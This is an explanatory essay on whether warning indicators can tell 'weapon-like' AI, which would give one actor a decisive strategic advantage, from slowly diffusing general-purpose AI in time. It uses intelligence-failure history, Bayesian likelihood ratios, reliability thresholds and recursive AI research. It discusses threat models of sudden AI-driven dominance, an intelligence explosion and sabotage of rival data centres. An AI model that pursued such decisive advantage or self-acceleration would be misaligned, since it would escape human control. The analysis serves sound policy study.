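# Why observable indicators may not separate weapon-like from general-purpose AI until late

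## What is the difference between weapon-like AI and general-purpose AI?

Weapon-like AI and general-purpose AI are two hypotheses about how advanced AI will change the balance of power, above all between states. Under the weapon-like hypothesis, the first actor to have a sufficiently advanced system gains a lead that its rivals cannot undo, as the sole owner of a superweapon would. Under the general-purpose hypothesis, AI is more like electricity or computing. Actors gain power from it through slow, wide adoption by many firms, governments and armies, and skill in using it matters more than being first to invent it.

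People also use "general-purpose AI" to mean a single model that can handle many kinds of tasks. Such a model could exist in either world, since the hypothesis is about where power comes from.

### Weapon-like AI

The central concept is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarises his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, however they respond. Even the strongest country in the world therefore lacks a decisive strategic advantage if the others can still deter it, copy it or combine against it.

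Bostrom's argument depends on how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next one when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In the historical technology races he looked at, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how fast the technology is improving. As a rough simplification, suppose capability is a single number and a follower travels the same path six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every two weeks, thirteen doublings fit into the six months and the factor is about 8,000.

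In a dissent he contributed to Grace's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread for two reasons. A small group usually does better by selling or leasing an invention than by hoarding it, and even with better tools it does research more slowly than everyone else put together. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how fast capabilities would change, and agreed that very fast changes would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

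Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built a national-security policy on the weapon-like possibility. They describe two tiers of advantage that an AI-enabled "superweapon" might bring:

- "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.
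- "Strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well, for instance through sensors that reveal where every missile submarine is, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

Only strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's standard, since a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons still has a way to resist. The three authors worry most about a state reaching monopoly through AI research automation, which means using AI to develop AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up AI development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

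From this they derive a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To stop a rival from completing such a project, a great power would first spy on it, then sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly through computer networks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres or threaten other assets. Knowing this, states would refrain from an all-out bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and they propose inspections to help. MAIM therefore relies heavily on intelligence, and it works well only if somebody can tell weapon-like AI development from the ordinary kind before the project is complete.

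Others doubt that even very advanced AI could deliver a monopoly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on how dangerous the race is. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal, against an opponent that can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other means of delivery. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This is a strong argument against the upper tier, but it does little to rule out subnuclear dominance and is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

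### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose technology is a basic advance with so many uses that nearly every part of the economy can adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, and computing is another. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, develops the best-known theory of how such technologies shift power between countries. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, Ding opposes the older "leading sectors" theory, which explained the rise of great powers by their dominance of a few new industries, such as textiles or chemicals. Ding holds instead that broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth, and with it national power.

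In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding said that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users". For a general-purpose technology, that population is close to the whole economy, so the country that benefits most is the one that gets the most users to adopt it well, which may not be the country that invented it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this way of thinking to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI's effects to be large. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Their example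 is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who installed it saved little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this forecast.

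In *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up essay from May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly disputed the idea of decisive strategic advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks, and many in Washington and the AI industry believe that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in private companies, have the relevant technical knowledge, and that secrets can't be kept on that scale, so models and methods spread quickly between countries. They rejected the idea that even a few months' lead would be critical, and said that what matters is which country makes better use of the technology.

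### Who gains, how fast, and whether followers catch up

If AI is weapon-like, the gain goes to whoever controls the leading system, which could be a company, a government that takes the company over, or a small group inside either. The decisive change takes months, perhaps less. Followers do not catch up, because the leader either advances faster than they can or uses its lead to stop them.

If AI is general-purpose, the country that adopts it best gains the most, and its advantage builds over decades. Followers soon match the leader's models but may take a very long time to match its economy, because using AI well depends on training, organisation and infrastructure that a country cannot copy quickly. This world need not be equal or peaceful. Ding's book is about how great powers overtake one another, and a country that adopts AI badly for thirty years could end up badly outmatched, though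 it would have had those years to notice and respond.

### Cases in between

The two hypotheses are the ends of a range, and several plausible futures lie between them. The one that is hard for an observer to identify is a general technology with a single decisive military use. AI might take twenty years to spread through hospitals, banks and factories, while one application, such as tracking submarines, undermined a rival's deterrent in a year or two. Civilian economic statistics would correctly show slow diffusion but would not measure the military effect.

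Nuclear technology has produced both weapons and a civilian power industry. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, where local fears about safety held the industry back in many countries. They use the contrast to argue that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so someone could accept everything in their essay about offices and factories and still think a weapon-like outcome possible. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize superweapons but also expect access to AI chips to become a basis of economic power, and they want states to compete on adoption.

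Another mixed case is AI that is extremely capable but has no single owner. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies work for different parties. Several developers might also reach the same capability threshold within weeks of each other.

The first country to gain a sudden advantage from AI could also lose it later. Jackson (2026), in the RAND research paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows Ding's image of a sprint to a step change in AI followed by a marathon of adoption. Jackson adds that the runners carry weights, because accidents, misuse and disruption reduce the benefits of AI. A country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could therefore overtake the winner of the sprint. It is also uncertain whether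 anyone would recognise the end of the sprint when it came.

### Why timing matters

Governments have roughly three kinds of response, and which one suits depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Denial means keeping rivals from getting advanced chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), or in the extreme case sabotaging their projects. Sharing means spreading AI widely, for example by publishing the weights, so that no one can monopolise it. Preparation means hardening power grids, computer networks and institutions against whatever threats emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that denial might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates the market in a few hands and creates single points of failure. Open release makes society more resilient if AI is normal, but it would make a superintelligence harder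 to control. They think a compromise between the two is unlikely to work.

Preparation avoids much of this, and they describe much of it as "no regret" policy, useful in any future. But preparation alone would not stop a rival that is about to gain a strategic monopoly, and some of the other choices are irreversible. Nobody can recall model weights after publication, and a government that bombs a data centre on a false alarm cannot undo the strike. If a government waits too long in a weapon-like world, its remaining options may depend on the winner's goodwill.

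Both camps therefore need early evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence especially important to consider if substantive evidence shows that an adversary is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but warns that deterrence risks military escalation. Narayanan and Kapoor, from the opposite side, cautiously favour openness for now and ask policymakers to be ready to change course if the trajectory changes, which requires noticing the change. False alarms are also dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming capability could provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have.

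### The claim that the two worlds separate late

The first atomic explosion left no doubt about what its builders had achieved. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI will bring no comparable event, because no particular level of capability has special significance. Someone who believes in weapon-like AI can agree that there will be no such event, but think this may be because a critical level exists and nobody outside will see a developer pass it.

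That is the late-separation claim: a weapon-like world and a general-purpose world may look much the same to an outside observer until little warning time remains, warning time being the interval between recognising a development and its taking effect. Models improve and money pours into data centres in both worlds, and an observation that is about equally probable in either does not help to tell them apart. The claim has four supports:

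- Threshold effects. Near a critical level, a small change in capability may cause a large change in outcome, so a smooth record of progress need not mean a smooth future.
- Unreleased models. A developer may have, and use internally, a system more capable than anything the public can test.
- Saturated benchmarks. On many standard tests the best models now score so high that the results no longer tell them apart.
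- Slow economic data. Official statistics appear after a delay and then undergo revision, and they record the effects of a technology only once people have put it to use.

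## What must an indicator do to tell the two apart in time?

To distinguish weapon-like AI from general-purpose AI in time, an indicator must be much more likely to appear with one than with the other, and it must appear early enough for a government to act on it. Many measurements meet only one of these requirements. Rising spending on data centres is visible years ahead, but it would occur in either case. A successful disarming attack would show that AI is weapon-like, but it would come too late for a government to act on.

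### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two hypotheses. Here it is the probability of the observation if AI is weapon-like, divided by its probability if AI is general-purpose. If an observer thinks an event has a 60% chance of occurring with weapon-like AI and a 50% chance with general-purpose AI, the ratio is 1.2, and the event should barely change anyone's mind. If the chances are 50% and 5%, the ratio is 10.

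Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much an observer's probability should change. The observer converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 20% chance of weapon-like AI and treats general-purpose AI as the only alternative. The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

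| Evidence | Odds afterwards | Probability of weapon-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| Four indicators with ratio 1.2, all repeating one signal | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 | about 23% |
| Four independent indicators with ratio 1.2 | 0.25 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 0.52 | about 34% |
| One indicator with ratio 10 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | about 71% |

It would take thirteen independent indicators with a ratio of 1.2 each to outweigh the single indicator with a ratio of 10. "Independent" means that, within either world, seeing one of them does not make the others more likely. Indicators of AI progress often fail this condition. One impressive new model can raise several benchmark scores, lift share prices and prompt alarmed commentary, and an observer who treats these as separate evidence counts one event several times. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense,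 describes a similar mistake in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). She calls it "false confirmation", in which the same information arrives from sources that look independent but share an origin.

Choosing the ratios is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) describes attempts to use Bayes' theorem in intelligence work. Analysts who later applied it to the evidence available before China's major intervention in the Korean War got odds of 3 to 1 in favour of intervention by mid-November 1950. Grabo thought the best-informed warning analysts might have said 5 to 1 at the time. She also noted that people start from different odds, and that an analyst who dislikes the answer can lower the ratios until it matches what he already felt. She valued the exercise mainly because it makes people examine each piece of evidence and find out where they disagree.

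For AI, the ratios depend even more on judgment. Nobody has seen a weapon-like AI arrive, so nobody can check how often a given sign preceded one.

### Warning time

Warning time starts only when somebody recognises a development, and it must cover the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out. If a government needs six months to agree on a plan and a year to protect its power grid, it needs eighteen months' warning. An indicator that gives only three months' warning comes too late for that plan, however high its likelihood ratio, although three months might be enough to disconnect the most vulnerable systems.

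Israel's experience in 1973 shows how little time a warning can leave to respond. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), Israel had counted on 48 hours' clear notice of an Egyptian attack to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its senior commanders realised only on 5 October that Egypt was not simply holding its annual exercise. They ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, and Egypt attacked that day.

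Observers also lose time between seeing evidence and accepting it. Grabo describes how US analysts tracking enemy units took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Once they had accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later ones. The evidence for the first regiments was unfamiliar, and Grabo found that analysts were slowest to accept unfamiliar evidence. Observers of AI should expect the same problem, since the first sign of a decisive capability may not resemble anything they already track.

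### False alarms and missed alarms

An indicator gives a false alarm if it points to weapon-like AI when AI is in fact general-purpose, and it misses an alarm if weapon-like AI arrives and it has given no sign. For most indicators, someone has to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms.

To see the trade-off, imagine 1,000 possible worlds, of which 200 are weapon-like, in line with the 20% starting probability.

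- A sensitive alarm sounds in 90% of the weapon-like worlds and 40% of the others. It gives 180 correct alarms and 320 false ones, and misses 20 threats.
- A strict alarm sounds in 50% of the weapon-like worlds and 5% of the others. It gives 100 correct alarms and only 40 false ones, but misses 100 threats.

The strict alarm is the indicator in the table with a ratio of 10, so when it sounds, the probability of weapon-like AI is again about 71%. Its silence is much less informative. It lowers the probability only from 20% to about 12%, because the alarm would also stay silent in half of all weapon-like worlds. Moving the alarm level reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

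The right alarm level depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If missing a threat would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, it makes sense to respond whenever the probability is above 10%. In a similar example from Grabo, the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Bombing a rival's data centre would need a far higher probability than moving ships, because it would do much more harm if the alarm were false and could not be undone. A government therefore needs a separate alarm level for each response it is considering.

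False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article from the CIA's archives, recalls that US analysts warned repeatedly about North Korea in the year before it invaded the South in June 1950. Similar troop movements had always turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres, so the preparations for the invasion did not stand out. A valid warning can also look false. Hitler postponed his attack on Western Europe several times, and Grabo notes that the warnings of each earlier date, though valid when issued, made people doubt the final one. If a warning leads a government to prevent an attack, sceptics may conclude that there was never a threat.

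### How warning analysts work

In about 1948, US intelligence agencies began to compile indicator lists, which set out steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, such as mobilising reservists or moving supplies forward. Analysts based the lists on general military logic, what they knew of the country's doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo uses "indicator" for an expected step and "indication" for evidence that somebody is taking it.

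*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's declassified CIA account, explains how analysts looked for steps that an enemy would take only, or most probably, after deciding to attack. In effect, they were looking for high likelihood ratios. Patton's colleagues also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range efforts to build up military strength to actions just before an attack. A country may build up its forces for many reasons, so the earliest signs were weak evidence. The urgent and costly steps near the end were much stronger evidence but left little time. An observer of AI faces the same trade-off between early signs and conclusive ones.

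The stages were harder to separate in practice. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, and by the time Grabo was writing, most lists no longer separated long-term from short-term preparations. She also wrote that ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and intelligence collectors will observe even fewer.

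Grabo advised assuming that the visible evidence is the minimum of what is happening. If one unit near a border has drawn its ammunition, others probably have too. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for entire missile regiments to Cuba, and no sign of this reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. US analysts noticed only what they could see on the high seas and in Cuba. Critics objected that this approach makes every oddity look ominous and connected. Grabo replied that, after a crisis, more of the information nearly always turns out to be relevant than people thought at the time. But her evidence comes from crises that did happen, so we can learn little from it about how many odd reports came to nothing in quieter years.

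Analysts also have to decide what counts as normal, which changes over time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet Union did not keep surface warships in the Mediterranean year-round. It later did, and the squadron gradually grew. Davis uses this example to show how what is abnormal one year becomes normal the next. People who follow AI closely may adjust in the same way, so that no single step in a long series of advances seems alarming.

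The methods transfer only partly to AI. Warning analysts looked for the traces a government left as it prepared for a war it had decided to fight. An AI developer, however, might cross a critical level without having decided to, or without knowing it. The lists also relied on experience of earlier wars. Patton admitted that the analysts had found no satisfactory indicators for missiles, which were then new. They hoped to write better lists once the United States had more experience with its own missiles.

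### Should governments wait for clear warning?

Copple argues that military planners should stop relying on "unambiguous warning", a signal so clear that everyone agrees war is coming. At one planning session Copple attended, US officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define the term and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple wants plans that start from ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness to fight.

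In 1973, Israel had plenty of information about Egypt, but its intelligence services believed that Egypt would not go to war without the ability to strike deep into Israel from the air and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. They watched Egyptian airfields and saw no sign that Egypt was ready. But Egypt had changed its plan and would cross the Suez Canal with ground forces instead. It had held exercises near the canal for years so that troops there would look normal, and two days before the attack Israel received word that Egypt had released 20,000 reservists. In terms of likelihood ratios, the Israelis thought an unready air force was almost impossible if war was coming, so they treated it as strong evidence of peace. More data on airfields would not have corrected their mistaken belief about how a war would start.

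The US commanders at Pearl Harbor received a war warning on 27 November 1941. Navy analysts expected Japan to attack Malaya, although an admiral in Hawaii had said almost a year earlier that the first attack would probably be an air strike on the base. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence, and a naval intelligence officer assumed that its carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, army radar operators detected the incoming aircraft, but the duty officer took them for American bombers and told the operators to ignore them. In Copple's account, the two commanders in Hawaii could have acted on the information they had, but waited for more to remove the remaining doubt.

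These cases show that waiting can be disastrous. They are less informative about the downsides of acting early, because Copple chose wars that took place and does not count the ambiguous warnings that came to nothing. Even a good warning may not be believed. Copple treats Ukraine as a success for US and British intelligence, which warned of a Russian attack three months ahead, yet the invasion caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe Putin was serious.

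Leaders sometimes do need proof. In September 1962, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo thinks a correct estimate would not have been enough for President Kennedy, who needed hard evidence to confront the Soviet Union and justify his actions to the world. A government that wants other countries to join it in stopping an AI project would have the same problem, but it could start strengthening its own networks on much weaker evidence. Patton describes a practical way to handle this, in which warnings grow stronger by stages. They begin by expressing a general sense of unease, then state which further events would mean that war might be close, and finally conclude firmly that an attack is coming.

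### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had expected a Soviet bomb, but not so soon. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 they estimated the Soviet Union would produce one between 1950 and 1953. With further analysis, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 the most probable one.

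They gave the same dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Steury says this was the last time the dates appeared, but Burr's (2009) introduction to a collection of declassified documents cites a CIA paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. That date was almost four years too late. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true for the earliest possible date.

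The analysts had received a strong indicator and discounted it. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. Reports in January 1947 put shipments at 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3–5 tons a year. According to Steury, so much calcium of such purity could only have a nuclear use. Shipping documents from July 1947 showed rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant.

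Calculations from the calcium suggested that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the country had too little ore for this, and concluded that the programme was going badly. Soviet miners were exploiting deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. Two years before the test, the calcium showed that the programme was much larger than the official estimates allowed, though it could not have revealed the test's date.

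The evidence that finally convinced them came after the event. On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. Burr notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had set off the other 111. The false alarms did little harm because experts could check each alert before anyone acted on it. This time several laboratories analysed the debris, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. A sensitive alarm followed by an accurate check can keep both kinds of error low.

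Even this late discovery left some time before the Soviet Union had an arsenal. By Burr's account, it could deliver very few bombs even at the end of 1951 and began large-scale production only in 1953. AI may allow less time between the first success and large-scale use, since a developer can copy a finished model as often as its computers allow. AI may also leave nothing like radioactive debris to detect. The analysts of the 1940s knew what kind of weapon they were looking for and disagreed only about when it would arrive, whereas observers of AI also disagree about whether the weapon is possible.

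The Soviet side had drawn an inference about the American bomb much earlier. In 1942, about three years before the first American test, the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign scientific journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's biographical note on Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build its own. Flerov had helped to discover a new form of nuclear fission, so he knew how strange it was for publication in such an active field to stop.

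The silence showed that a project probably existed, but not when it would succeed. Flerov did not return from the front until 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the work. A similar silence in AI research would be harder to interpret. Companies keep methods from competitors and would do so whether AI was weapon-like or general-purpose, so secrecy by itself has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. It would be more revealing if several companies stopped publishing on one subject at the same time without an obvious business reason.

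### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was a false alarm. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Fear of falling behind became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had photographed much of the country, a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The actual number was probably four. By then President Kennedy had sped up the American missile programme.

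Analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build such missiles, but wrong to infer from this what it would build. A successful test flight had to come before any missile force, large or small, so it did little to show which was coming. Soviet leaders also had reason to boast about their missiles whether they had many or few. Someone who treats an impressive AI demonstration as proof that its owner is about to dominate its rivals may be making the same mistake.

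The comparison with the missile gap is weakest on how the question was settled. Missile launchers are large, so once satellites could photograph them, analysts could answer most of the question by counting. Counting data centres would not reveal what the models inside them can do. The missile gap also concerned the size of a force whose basic effects both sides understood, whereas a state that suspected a rival of having decisive AI might have to guess at both the AI's power and its purpose.

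## How could steady progress produce a sudden strategic advantage?

Steady progress in AI could produce a sudden strategic advantage if the advantage depends on some quantity, such as reliability, reaching a critical level. This threshold effect does not require a jump in the technology itself, and large technological jumps have historically been uncommon.

Steady progress could produce a sudden strategic advantage in at least four ways. AI could become reliable enough to finish very long tasks, learn to do the last few tasks that hold up a project, speed up its own development, or help a state find almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

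### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an AI system has to complete 100 steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success, the system's chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula: if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. For a 50% chance of finishing, the longest task is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%.

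| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625% | 94% | 54% |

On the 1,000-step task alone, the success rate would stay near zero at first, then rise from under 1% to over 50% in three halvings of the error rate. For any long task, going from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half halvings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, showing that the length of task leading models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If each doubling came from halving the error rate, the rise from 10% to 90% would take a little over a year. That is little time for a government to respond, but one that tracked error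 rates would see the rise coming.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that if a model's error rate is constant, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so success falls off more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that this gradual curve may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Success on a particular operation could therefore rise more sharply than the average.

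Multiplying single-step accuracy to predict success on a long task is also risky. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total. One model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Seeing its own earlier errors made a model more likely to err again, although models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In four experiments on two other models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

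Checking has the opposite effect. If a second system catches nine out of ten mistakes, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the underlying model hasn't improved. An outsider who tested only the model would miss this gain.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, for example, smaller models scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above a certain model size. If abilities like arithmetic can appear this way, dangerous ones might too.

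Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods that gave little or no partial credit. Wei and colleagues had warned that strict scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden.

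Scoring doesn't seem to explain every sudden jump in ability. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tests models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Developers can track this error as it falls smoothly during training, but they learn where the threshold is only after some model has passed it.

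The all-or-nothing score may be the right one for strategy, because some cyberattacks fail completely if the defender notices any one step. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues could help predict jumps in that score, since a smooth measure may underlie them, but it doesn't make the jump in consequences any smaller.

### The last tasks that AI cannot do

If AI does a share f of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − f) times as fast. This is a version of Amdahl's Law, a 1967 result about computers that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people's work with AI. Automating the first half of a job only doubles its speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

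AI research may still be on the flat part of this curve. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026, AI did 1% of the research and development work at the AI company Anthropic with people supervising it only at a high level. By August the figure was 26%. If AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a way to estimate how long the steep part would last. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Going from 90% to 99% automation would then take about two and a half doublings, or roughly eight months at the recent pace.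 This estimate is rough because METR's tasks may not represent AI research well, and a company may not hand over work as soon as AI can do it.

The formula also exaggerates the jump if automated work takes any time. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson simulated the wider transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's mental work to AI that could automate all of it. The median transition took about three years, but 10% of runs took less than ten months and 10% took more than twelve years.

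Economists often use the same arithmetic to argue for slow change. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links" and expects large economic gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this idea into a model of US growth and conclude that weak links restrain a growth explosion. An observer should therefore expect modest early gains whether AI is weapon-like or general-purpose.

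Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. Production requires every link to work, but an attacker may need to break only one. AI that is superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run a bank.

### AI research that speeds itself up

AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop, which may or may not be strong enough to accelerate progress without more chips or people. Chan and colleagues describe software quality with a single number, A, which grows at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers add, given that some duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They assume that if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the supply of researchers, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate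 of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β.

The ratio r = λ/β, the return to research effort, is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds itself up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through a case where λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (so r is about 1.39) and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Only λ changes in the table, which shows how strongly the results depend on r.

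| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | about 6 years | 0.3 times the initial pace |
| 1 | same length | about 3.4 years | unchanged |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | about 2.8 years | 1.6 times |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | about 1.4 years | 11 times |

An r slightly above 1 makes little difference at first, so a sudden acceleration requires r to be well above 1. If it is, Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a lead of a few months becomes a wider gap in capability. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate.

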